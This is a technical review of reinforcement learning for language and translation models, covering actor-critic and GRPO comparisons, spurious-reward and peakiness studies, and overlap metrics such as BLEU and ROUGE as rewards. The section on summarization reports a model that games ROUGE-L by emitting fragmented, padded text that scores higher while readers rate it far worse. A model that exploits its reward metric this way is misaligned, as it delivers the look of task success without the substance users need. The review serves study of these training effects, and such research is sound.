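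The likelihood term was also important on IWSLT when the actor had a stronger encoder. With beam search, actor-critic training alone raised BLEU only from 27.56 to 27.75, and adding the likelihood term brought it to 28.53.

### Soft actor-critic for translation

Ive, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Supervised and Unsupervised Rewards in Machine Translation*, addressed the deterministic actor more directly. They adapted soft actor-critic, a method from robotics that adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

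objective = E[Σₜ (reward + α × entropy of the next-token distribution)]

The actor is now rewarded for keeping several words likely, and the critic's values include the entropy expected at later steps. Adjusting the weight α automatically during training produced sentences that were too short, so the researchers fixed it at 0.01.

The method also trains the critic on random draws from a replay memory of earlier outputs and their rewards, so consecutive training examples are less alike. To prevent overestimates, it trains two critics and uses the lower of their values. In this setup, Ive and colleagues did not find the variance penalty useful. When BLEU is the reward, the critics still encode the reference.

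On IWSLT 2014, soft actor-critic did not improve on likelihood training (29.6 BLEU against 29.8). The results were better on text unlike the training data. Models trained to translate image descriptions from English to French gained 0.4 points on the most similar test set, 0.8 on a less similar one and 1.6 on descriptions from a third collection. Only the 0.8-point gain is marked as statistically significant in the paper. From English to German, the corresponding changes were −0.4, 0 and +0.5. This suggests that the entropy term reduces overfitting, but the effect is small.

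### A reward that does not count matching words

In *SURF*, Anuchitanukul and Ive (2022) replaced BLEU with a reward they call unsupervised. A pretrained language model rates the fluency of each prefix, and a multilingual model measures how close its meaning is to the source sentence. Neither score counts words shared with a reference. However, the method scales both scores relative to those of the reference, and the critic also encodes the reference, so the method still cannot train on untranslated text.

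The paper compares two types of critic. One predicts a value for every possible next token, as in the 2016 work. The other predicts only V, the average reward still to come after the prefix. A token's advantage is its reward plus the change in V that it causes.

Training used 13 million German-English pairs of film and television subtitles. On IWSLT talks, which differ a lot from subtitles, likelihood training scored 27.3 BLEU. Training with a critic that estimates a value for every token raised this to 32.4 with BLEU as the reward and 33.1 with the new reward, so most of the gain did not depend on the choice of reward.

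The choice of reward mattered much more when several actors trained in parallel with critics that estimate the value of only the prefix. Training on BLEU then lowered the score to 22.2, while training on the new reward raised it to 32.8. Anuchitanukul and Ive attribute the drop to BLEU being a sparse reward. One of the two researchers also ranked 50 translations from each test set and preferred those from models trained on the new reward, but this is weak evidence that the translations were better.

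### Why group baselines replaced critics

Critics that value the prefix became standard in language-model training with PPO. They feed into the advantage through generalized advantage estimation (GAE). For each token, GAE takes the surprise in the critic's prediction:

δ = reward + V(prefix with the token) − V(prefix without it)

The advantage is the sum of this surprise and all later ones, with each later one multiplied by one more factor of λ than the one before it. At λ = 0, the advantage is only the token's own surprise. At λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel out, so if the reward arrives only at the end, the advantage is the final reward minus V.

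Consider again the actor that writes "the" 40% of the time and "a" otherwise. A perfect critic would predict 0.72 for every prefix up to "the cat sat on" and 0.54 once "a" has followed. The advantages for "the cat sat on a mat" would be:

| Method | the, cat, sat, on | a | mat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward as the baseline | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Critic with λ = 1 | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Critic with λ = 0 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |

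Only the last row assigns the entire penalty to the incorrect word, but it depends entirely on the critic's accuracy. At λ = 1, an inaccurate critic adds noise but no bias.

GRPO does not assign credit to individual tokens. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that most open-source developers dropped critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded without one, to save memory, simplify their code and avoid unreliable value estimates. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a critic roughly doubles memory use during training.

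Smaller critics would use less compute, but *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that a single small critic performs worse than one as large as the actor. Combining several small critics helps little if they start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data, because they then make nearly identical predictions.

### Repairing critics for long outputs

Critics also failed for reasons that developers could fix. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identified two causes of PPO's breakdown when models wrote long chains of reasoning.

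The critic started out biased because developers usually initialized it from a reward model, which is trained on a different objective. *VAPO* (2025) therefore first trains the critic on samples from a fixed policy, as Bahdanau and colleagues had done with their frozen actor.

The other cause was that the final reward had too little weight in the advantages of early tokens. With λ at 0.95, its weight is only 0.6% for a token 100 positions before the end, and reasoning chains can be thousands of tokens long. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) notes that the DeepSeek-R1 paper compared only λ values of 0.95 and 1. In *Le Critique*'s test with outputs of up to 8,192 tokens, a λ of 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards than a λ of 1. Some of the early evidence against critics therefore reflects a poor choice of λ.

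Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for further causes by training a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach almost 100% on such a set, so any failure points to a fault in the training. They made several changes:

- They limited the critic's predictions to the range of the reward. With rewards of 0 or 1, an ordinary critic sometimes predicted values outside that range, which made training unstable.
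- They trained the critic on the observed final reward (λ = 1) but kept a lower λ for the actor's advantages.
- They stopped dividing the advantages by each batch's standard deviation, which causes the same trouble as in GRPO once the model solves nearly every problem.
- They adjusted λ to the length of the output, as *VAPO* does, so that the final reward keeps about the same weight at the first token however long the output is.

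The second change reverses the result from 2016, when Monte Carlo targets reduced BLEU from 23.16 to 16.36. Qi and colleagues found that a bootstrapped critic can appear to predict its targets almost perfectly while predicting the real outcome badly, because the targets contain its own earlier predictions. The two experiments differ in many ways. Recent critics may handle noisy targets better because they start from a pretrained language model and predict one number per prefix, whereas the 2016 critic started from random parameters and had to estimate a value for every word in the vocabulary.

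With these changes, training with a critic and one answer per problem matched or exceeded training with a group baseline and 16 answers per problem, in models with up to 30 billion parameters. Both methods used the same total number of answers, but the comparison did not include the critic's extra computation.

### Critics that receive the answer

Researchers have also recently returned to giving the critic information that the actor lacks. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, this is safe at λ = 1 when the extra information, given the prefix, does not depend on the token that the actor is about to choose. A reference solution meets this condition, but the output's own final reward does not. A critic that received the reward could predict it exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the actor would learn nothing.

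Their method keeps the sampled reward and subtracts the prediction of a critic that receives the correct answer as input. REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline, which had the best IWSLT scores in the main comparison of 2016, uses the same idea. In tests on four-billion-parameter models, the method outperformed training with an ordinary critic in every setting. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic received the solved grid and so did not have to work out whether a partly filled grid could still lead to a solution.

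The critic can also be given other answers to the same problem instead of a reference. On a task of predicting program inputs and outputs, a critic that received three such answers and their rewards did better than the group average, while an ordinary critic did slightly worse.

Venkatraman and colleagues also combined the two baselines:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other outputs + ρ × critic's prediction

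Training starts with ρ at 0 and adjusts it according to how well each part of the mixture predicted the rewards in earlier batches. The mixture beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It did better than the group average on two of them, equally well on one, and worse on Sudoku.

A critic that predicts better does not always train a better actor. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues on mathematics problems, a critic with access to the correct answer explained 97% of the variation in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for one without it, but the accuracy of the trained models differed by at most 0.9 points. The two critics' predictions were almost equally good near the start of a response, before most of it had been generated. Qi and colleagues found that access to the correct answer sped up learning but led to earlier overfitting on their small dataset.

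### When a critic is worth its cost

Training agents that use tools has given developers another reason to reconsider critics. Some tasks take much longer than others, and computing a group baseline means waiting for the slowest attempt in each group. By then the model may have changed, leaving the finished attempts out of date. Hou and colleagues avoid the wait by using one attempt per task and a critic, which they update twice for each actor update. With 128 attempts per batch, a model trained this way solved 29.8% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark, compared with 27.0% for one trained using GRPO with the same clipping rule. Developers used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

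That comparison covers only one batch size, and Wei and colleagues show that the result depends on it. Averaging over a larger batch reduces noise but does not remove bias. A critic should therefore help most when batches are small, and group baselines should catch up as they grow. The researchers tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, most of them on simulated control tasks and 96 on language models. The table shows average test scores for the language models, with the best of the PPO variants at each batch size:

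| Task | Outputs per batch | GRPO | Best PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Computer terminal tasks | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Computer terminal tasks | 512 | 32.9 | 38.8 |
| Computer terminal tasks | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

Choosing the best variant each time slightly favours PPO, and the terminal results come from a single training run per setting. The pattern is still clear, and it also holds for processor time. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 outputs per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the processor time. With 2,048 outputs per batch, GRPO reached the same score as PPO using 18 to 29% less processor time.

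*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) avoids both groups and critics. It uses one attempt per task and limits how strongly long failed attempts affect the update. *Li²SAO* (2026) keeps the critic but treats its errors early in training as the main difficulty when developers skip the compute-intensive pretraining.

None of the comparisons by Wei, Hou, Qi and Venkatraman used BLEU or another overlap metric. In the control tasks, though, group baselines matched critics at smaller batch sizes when the tasks were shorter. If the same holds for translation, where a sentence has only a few dozen tokens, a critic would be worth training mainly when developers can use very few samples per update.

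## Whether the reward causes the improvement

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that when BLEU rises after training on BLEU, much of the gain may come from a side effect of training rather than from the reward teaching the model which translations are better. The proposed side effect is that the model becomes more confident in the tokens it already preferred. They called this the peakiness effect, where peakiness is how much of the probability lies on the few most likely tokens.

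### Where minimum risk training settles

Part of their criticism is theoretical. To prove that minimum risk training does not always maximize the expected reward, Choshen and colleagues constructed a small example. A single parameter θ between 0 and 0.5 controls three outputs:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25. But if training samples two outputs at a time, the average update at that point is still positive, and θ keeps rising to about 0.295. The update estimates are biased because a pair with the same output twice gives that output a weight of 1 whatever θ is, so it produces no update. At θ = 0.25, this happens in 47% of pairs.

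The example disproves the general guarantee, but the expected reward at 0.295 is only slightly lower than at the optimum (0.5605 compared with 0.5625).

### How a constant reward makes a model peakier

REINFORCE follows the right gradient on average, but it can still increase peakiness when the reward carries no information. Suppose two outputs have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and both always get a reward of 1, with no baseline. At a learning rate of 1, one update raises the first output's probability to 0.81 if the model samples it and lowers it to 0.37 if the model samples the other one. The average change in the logits is zero, as it should be when neither output is better, but the larger of the two probabilities rises from 0.70 to 0.76 on average. The output that gained is also more likely to be sampled next and gain again.

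Choshen and colleagues measured this effect in simulations of a single token choice from a vocabulary of 30,715. The starting probabilities came from a trained translation model. One update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

They then tested whether an informative reward could make the best token the most likely one. The best token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start received 1, and all others received 0. The best token became the most likely within 100,000 updates only if it started as the second most likely. If it started below fourth, its probability barely changed after a million updates, which they estimate is about as many as a real training run makes. Minimum risk training gave similar results, although it increased peakiness only slightly.

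The cause is sampling. A token with a probability of 0.001 is drawn about once in 1,000 samples, and until it is drawn, the updates favour other tokens that are. In the researchers' translation model, the reference token was already the most likely one about two thirds of the time. In about half of the remaining cases, it ranked fourth or lower. By this estimate, REINFORCE could not fix roughly a sixth of all token choices.

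However, the simulation learns each choice separately, which is an important difference from real models. A translation model shares its parameters across all prefixes, so an update after one prefix can also raise the probability of the right token after similar ones.

### The same gain from a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues therefore also trained a full German-English model. Training with BLEU as the reward raised its test score from 30.31 to 30.73, and the average entropy of its next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82. They then repeated the run with a constant reward of 1 and got 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84.

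The ranks of the reference tokens changed much as the simulations had predicted. More tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change further down. Subtracting a constant to make the average reward zero stopped the model from learning at all, which is surprising because centring the reward normally speeds up REINFORCE.

This is good evidence that the information in BLEU contributed almost nothing to this 0.4-point gain. The evidence that peakiness caused the gain is weaker. Entropy fell and BLEU rose in the same run, but no experiment changed only the translation model's peakiness.

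### Adapting a model to a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the test in two situations. In the first, they trained a model on the IWSLT14 talks and then trained it on rewards with the same data. In the second, they started with a model trained on a different dataset, WMT15, and adapted it to the talks. They also varied the sampling temperature (higher values make unlikely tokens more frequent), subtracted the average past reward as a baseline, and rescaled the rewards to run from −0.5 to 0.5. All BLEU scores in the table are for beam search that keeps five partial outputs, and the last column is for the new domain.

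| Training on IWSLT14 | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 | 79% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, rescaled | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
| BLEU reward, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 | 95% |
| BLEU reward, baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
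| BLEU reward, baseline, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 | 95% |
| Minimum risk, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |
| Maximum likelihood on the references | | 29.38 | 25% |

Within one domain, no method gained much more than half a point. In the new domain, the best policy-gradient variant achieved half the improvement from training on the references, and minimum risk training achieved three quarters. With a constant reward, the score was identical to the starting model's in all three runs, probably because no later checkpoint scored better than the first on the validation data. With a tenth of the learning rate, the constant reward gained 0.09 points. Training the model on its own translations of the new sentences gained at most 0.1 points, so seeing new inputs does not explain the improvement either.

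The last column shows that peakiness alone is not enough to improve a model. The constant reward increased peakiness the most and did not help, while training on the references increased it the least and helped the most. Among the runs with a BLEU reward, the peakier models mostly scored higher. But a model that learns the right words also becomes more confident in them, so peakiness can accompany learning without causing it. The probabilities of the reference tokens show whether a peakier model has also learned the right words. They rose by 0.10 on average with the plain BLEU reward and fell by 0.12 with the constant reward.

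### Why the two studies disagree

Choshen and colleagues' model had already trained on the kind of text it was later rewarded for, so it had little left to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found only small gains in that situation, and they suggest this is why a constant reward could do about as well as a real one. A constant-reward run can show whether the reward mattered in one setting, but not that rewards would be useless for a model with more to learn.

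Without a baseline, BLEU rewards reinforce bad translations as well as good ones, much as a constant reward does. Adding a baseline raised the score in the new domain by almost two points.

The remaining contradiction is in the same-domain setting, where the constant reward gained 0.4 points in one study and 0.01 in the other. The two studies used different networks, optimizers and learning rates, and neither shows which difference was responsible.

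### Random rewards in mathematics

The question returned in 2025 with much larger effects. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark. They compared a reward for correct answers with several substitutes:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
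|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the model's training data was collected, where the substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. It also mostly disappeared in other model families, with Llama and OLMo models improving little or getting worse under random rewards.

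Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The result with random rewards resembles the peakiness effect at the level of whole strategies, since training strengthened an existing tendency that happened to be useful.

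### How random rewards can change a model

On average, random rewards should have no effect, because each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. One explanation for any effect they do have is that GRPO's clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its original value, clipping cancels updates that would raise it further but not updates that would lower it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at 0.85, which puts the limit at 1.02. No probability can reach that, so clipping never stops this token's probability from rising. Clipping therefore favors tokens that are already likely.

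In the first experiments of Shao and colleagues, the gain disappeared without clipping, and the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as the explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found results consistent with this explanation. Under random rewards, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline stayed flat, as theory predicts, while GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. In a test with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start, and plain REINFORCE did not.

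Chen, Li and colleagues disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped term's. Accuracy often improved without clipping even though entropy rose, so greater confidence can't be the general explanation for the gains. With clipping, entropy fell, but accuracy could decline. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved.

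The paper's own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. It defines the damage as the total advantage that correct answers lose when random rewards replace accurate ones. If n of G sampled answers are correct, the average damage is n(G − n)/G, which equals the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers. Random rewards therefore give correct answers no advantage on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

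### Memorized problems

The model may also have already seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problems word for word. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced a steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat template, a fixed format around each question that had lowered the untrained model's score.

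*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise reports only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

Memorization does not fully explain the improvement. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated problems and two checkpoints of one OLMo model, from just before and just after the start of mid-training, a stage with more curated and task-focused data. They trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. The effect of a random reward therefore depends on the model being trained, not only on the quality of the answers.

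Gains varied widely between runs. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounts for over 90% of the group's total gain, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards seem to move the model in a random walk that occasionally ends at a much higher accuracy. Picking the best run by its test accuracy then supplies the information about correct answers that the reward lacked.

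According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, it is still unclear whether clipping, memorization or model strength explains the improvement, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### Sharpening or new abilities

Even accurate rewards might only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, an effect researchers call sharpening. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

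Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 10.5% to 45%. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 96% to 50%, because the trained model never solves the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in another benchmark, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25. Training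 a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

As with the low-ranked tokens in translation, the limit arises because training can reinforce only what the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this explanation for standard training, where a problem with no correct attempts provides nothing to reinforce, but argues that a suitable curriculum of training problems can move the limit. There is also some evidence that standard training can produce new ability. On Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, training with accurate rewards took the Qwen model past the best score it had previously reached in 16 attempts, although Yue and colleagues used many more attempts.

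Accuracy before training is a poor guide to how much a model can improve with training. Two of the OLMo checkpoints that Mao and colleagues tested each solved 3.5% of the problems at first. After training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

Whether training sharpens the model is a separate question from whether the reward matters. A model that can already produce a good translation once in 100 attempts may still need an informative reward to produce it more often. The domain-adaptation results fit this description, because BLEU rewards made the reference words more likely and a constant reward made them less likely.

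### Controls for a study of rewards

To attribute a gain to a reward, researchers need to compare training on that reward with training that differs only in the information the reward carries. A constant reward provides this comparison for REINFORCE without a baseline. The constant-reward run should have its own learning rate, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that a constant reward at the usual rate made the model worse.

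A constant reward is not a useful control for most current methods, because they learn nothing when every output gets the same reward. Shao and colleagues confirmed this for GRPO, and it is also true of minimum risk training and leave-one-out baselines. These methods need a random reward instead. A good way to produce one is to shuffle the real rewards among the outputs for the same input, which keeps the size and spread of the advantages and removes only their connection to quality. The next section describes a random-reward run from the BLEUBERI experiments with BLEU. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls for all work of this kind, along with tests on several model families. The spread in Mao and colleagues' results means that a control also needs many random seeds, and that the average over them matters more than the best run.

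Researchers can test for peakiness directly by lowering the untrained model's temperature until its average entropy equals that of the trained model. For Choshen and colleagues' model, this would mean reducing the entropy from 3.45 to 2.82. If the adjusted model scores as well as the trained one, greater confidence is enough to explain the gain.

Under greedy decoding, this control cannot detect every effect of sharpening. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31, but greedy decoding still picks the first token, so the output never changes. Uniform sharpening therefore cannot explain a gain measured with greedy decoding, such as the rise from 33.49 to 34.52 that minimum risk training produced within one domain. Uneven sharpening still could, because updates after one prefix can change the order of tokens after another. To rule that out, the matched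 model must be trained with a constant or random reward and stopped when its entropy reaches the same level.

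## What a generator learns when overlap with a reference is the reward

A control such as a random reward can show that the information in a metric caused a gain, but not that the text got better. A score based on shared words can rise while readers see no improvement, or even find the text worse. Researchers saw this in translation and summarization in 2016 and 2017. In 2025, training large language models on BLEU worked much better, though other overlap metrics still caused problems.

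### Higher scores and worse text

In 2016, Google introduced a neural translation system to replace its phrase-based one. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the new system made about 60% fewer errors on several popular language pairs in human side-by-side comparisons. Google also tried refining the models with reinforcement learning after maximum-likelihood training. According to QData's reading-group slides on the paper, also titled *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, refinement slightly raised the BLEU scores of eight-model ensembles but slightly lowered the ratings people gave the translations on a scale from 0 to 6. Google left this stage out of its production system, so the large drop in errors apparently did not depend on it. Both differences were small, which suggests that refinement made no noticeable difference to readers rather than making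 the translations worse.

The harm was plain in a summarization experiment. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model on 287,113 CNN and Daily Mail articles, using self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward. They then showed crowd workers 100 test articles with the competing summaries, without revealing which model wrote each one. Five workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important points.

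| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and by far the worst readability. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. One, about a motor race, begins with two sensible sentences and trails off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the maximum-likelihood summary of the same article.

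Adding the maximum-likelihood loss repaired the text and kept part of the ROUGE gain. The loss had a weight of 0.0016 and the reward 0.9984, although the two losses differ in scale. The addition probably works because reference summaries almost never contain a sentence such as "Lewis Hamilton has.", so maximum likelihood makes it less probable whatever its ROUGE score. The combined model's lead over plain maximum likelihood is much smaller than the damage it avoids, and the paper gives no margin of error for the lead.

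### Why fragments score well

ROUGE-L matches words that appear in the same order in the output and the reference, even if there are gaps between them. Paulus and colleagues report the F1 version, which balances precision and recall. The score is 2m/(c + r), where m is the number of matching words, c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference. Scoring software usually ignores punctuation. For the reference "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the cat sat on. the. mat. and." scores 12/13, or 0.92, while the fluent "the cat sat on a mat" scores 10/12, or 0.83.

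The formula also shows when an extra word pays off. Suppose the model appends a word that has a probability q of extending the match. The expected score becomes 2(m + q)/(c + r + 1), which is higher than before whenever

q > m/(c + r)

Adding a word raises the expected ROUGE-L score if the word's chance of matching the reference is more than half the current score. The maximum-likelihood summarizer scored about 0.35, so adding any word with a better than 18% chance of matching would raise its score on average, whether or not the word completed a sentence.

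For ROUGE-2, where the score was about 0.15, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 7% for each extra two-word sequence. Such sequences are harder to match, but the low threshold may explain why, when Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

BLEU discourages padding. Each extra word adds one new sequence of each length from one to four words, and the score usually falls unless several of these match the reference. If the output is shorter than the reference, however, adding words also reduces the brevity penalty. BLEU therefore favours outputs about as long as the reference, which makes the choice of reference important.

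### BLEU and the preferences of chatbot users

BLEU looks like an even worse reward for open-ended requests, since two good poems about autumn may share few phrases. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *BLEUBERI* before training any model. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and had other language models write references. They then counted how often users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

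| Scoring method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives the lower figure for the largest reward model in its introduction and the higher one with its results. Which figure is used matters little, because with 889 prompts each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BLEU with five references came close to both reward models. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU still reached over 72%.

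Word matching can pick the better answer. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference had a heading for each language and gave the figure as 6.1 billion. An answer with both headings and the right figure scored 0.18, while a rambling answer with wrong figures scored 0.10. The phrases that the better answer shared with the reference covered the requested format and the central fact.

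In a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on reasoning and especially mathematics. Equivalent expressions can look different, so an output that gives the answer as 1/2 earns nothing for it if the reference gives 0.5. A wrong solution that reuses the reference's phrases can still score well.

### Training on BLEU with GRPO

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward for GRPO. They started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from an existing instruction dataset. People had written about 45% of the references, and language models the rest. For training they kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU, and sampled eight answers to each. GPT-4.1-mini graded the trained models on four benchmarks of instruction following. The table shows the average scores out of 100:

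| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Maximum likelihood, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Maximum likelihood, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

A random reward barely helped Qwen2.5-7B and made Qwen2.5-3B worse, so the gains from training with BLEU depended on the information in the score. Training with BLEU worked nearly as well as training with the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly better on Llama, and worse on Qwen2.5-3B.

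The last row weakens the case for using BLEU as a reward. Plain maximum likelihood on the same references, with the same number of update steps, did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Maximum likelihood trained on each reference several times, whereas GRPO used each prompt once, but maximum-likelihood steps take less compute. The experiment shows that BLEU can stand in for a reward model, but it doesn't show that rewarding overlap is better than imitating the reference directly.

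Because another language model graded the benchmarks, Chang and colleagues also had two people compare 120 pairs of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B models trained with BLEU and with the reward model, without knowing which was which. One annotator judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator may have preferred the reward model's answers more often than BLEU's. Both annotators were co-authors, and they agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison rules out the kind of collapse that Paulus and colleagues saw, but it is too small to rank the two rewards.

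Training on BLEU also seemed to make answers more accurate. An automatic checker split each answer into separate claims and looked for support in web search results. The table shows the percentage of claims with support:

| Questions | Maximum likelihood | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current facts (FreshQA) | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
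| History (AskHistorians) | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |

On a combined measure that also rewards giving enough supported claims, the BLEU model scored highest on the last two sets and tied with the model trained with the reward model on FreshQA. The BLEU model probably didn't learn many new facts from 5,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, but it may have learned to add fewer doubtful details, since a wrong date or name breaks up the matching phrases around it. Its answers on FreshQA were about half as long as the other model's. The checker does not test whether an answer addresses the question.

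Some of what the models learned did not come from the references. After BLEU training, Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 3B model began 52% that way, although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Training with the reward model produced "Sure!" instead, in 35% and 71% of answers respectively. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies slight preferences from pretraining, much as the peakiness effect strengthens tokens that are already likely.

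### How much depends on the references

The choice of training examples and references changed the result more than the choice between BLEU and a reward model. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 after training on the prompts where its BLEU was lowest, 40.7 after training on random prompts, and 33.4 after training on prompts where its BLEU was already high. The last score is slightly below the model's score before training.

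Changing only the source of the references for the 1,000 hardest prompts gave these averages:

| References | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original dataset (human and machine) | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
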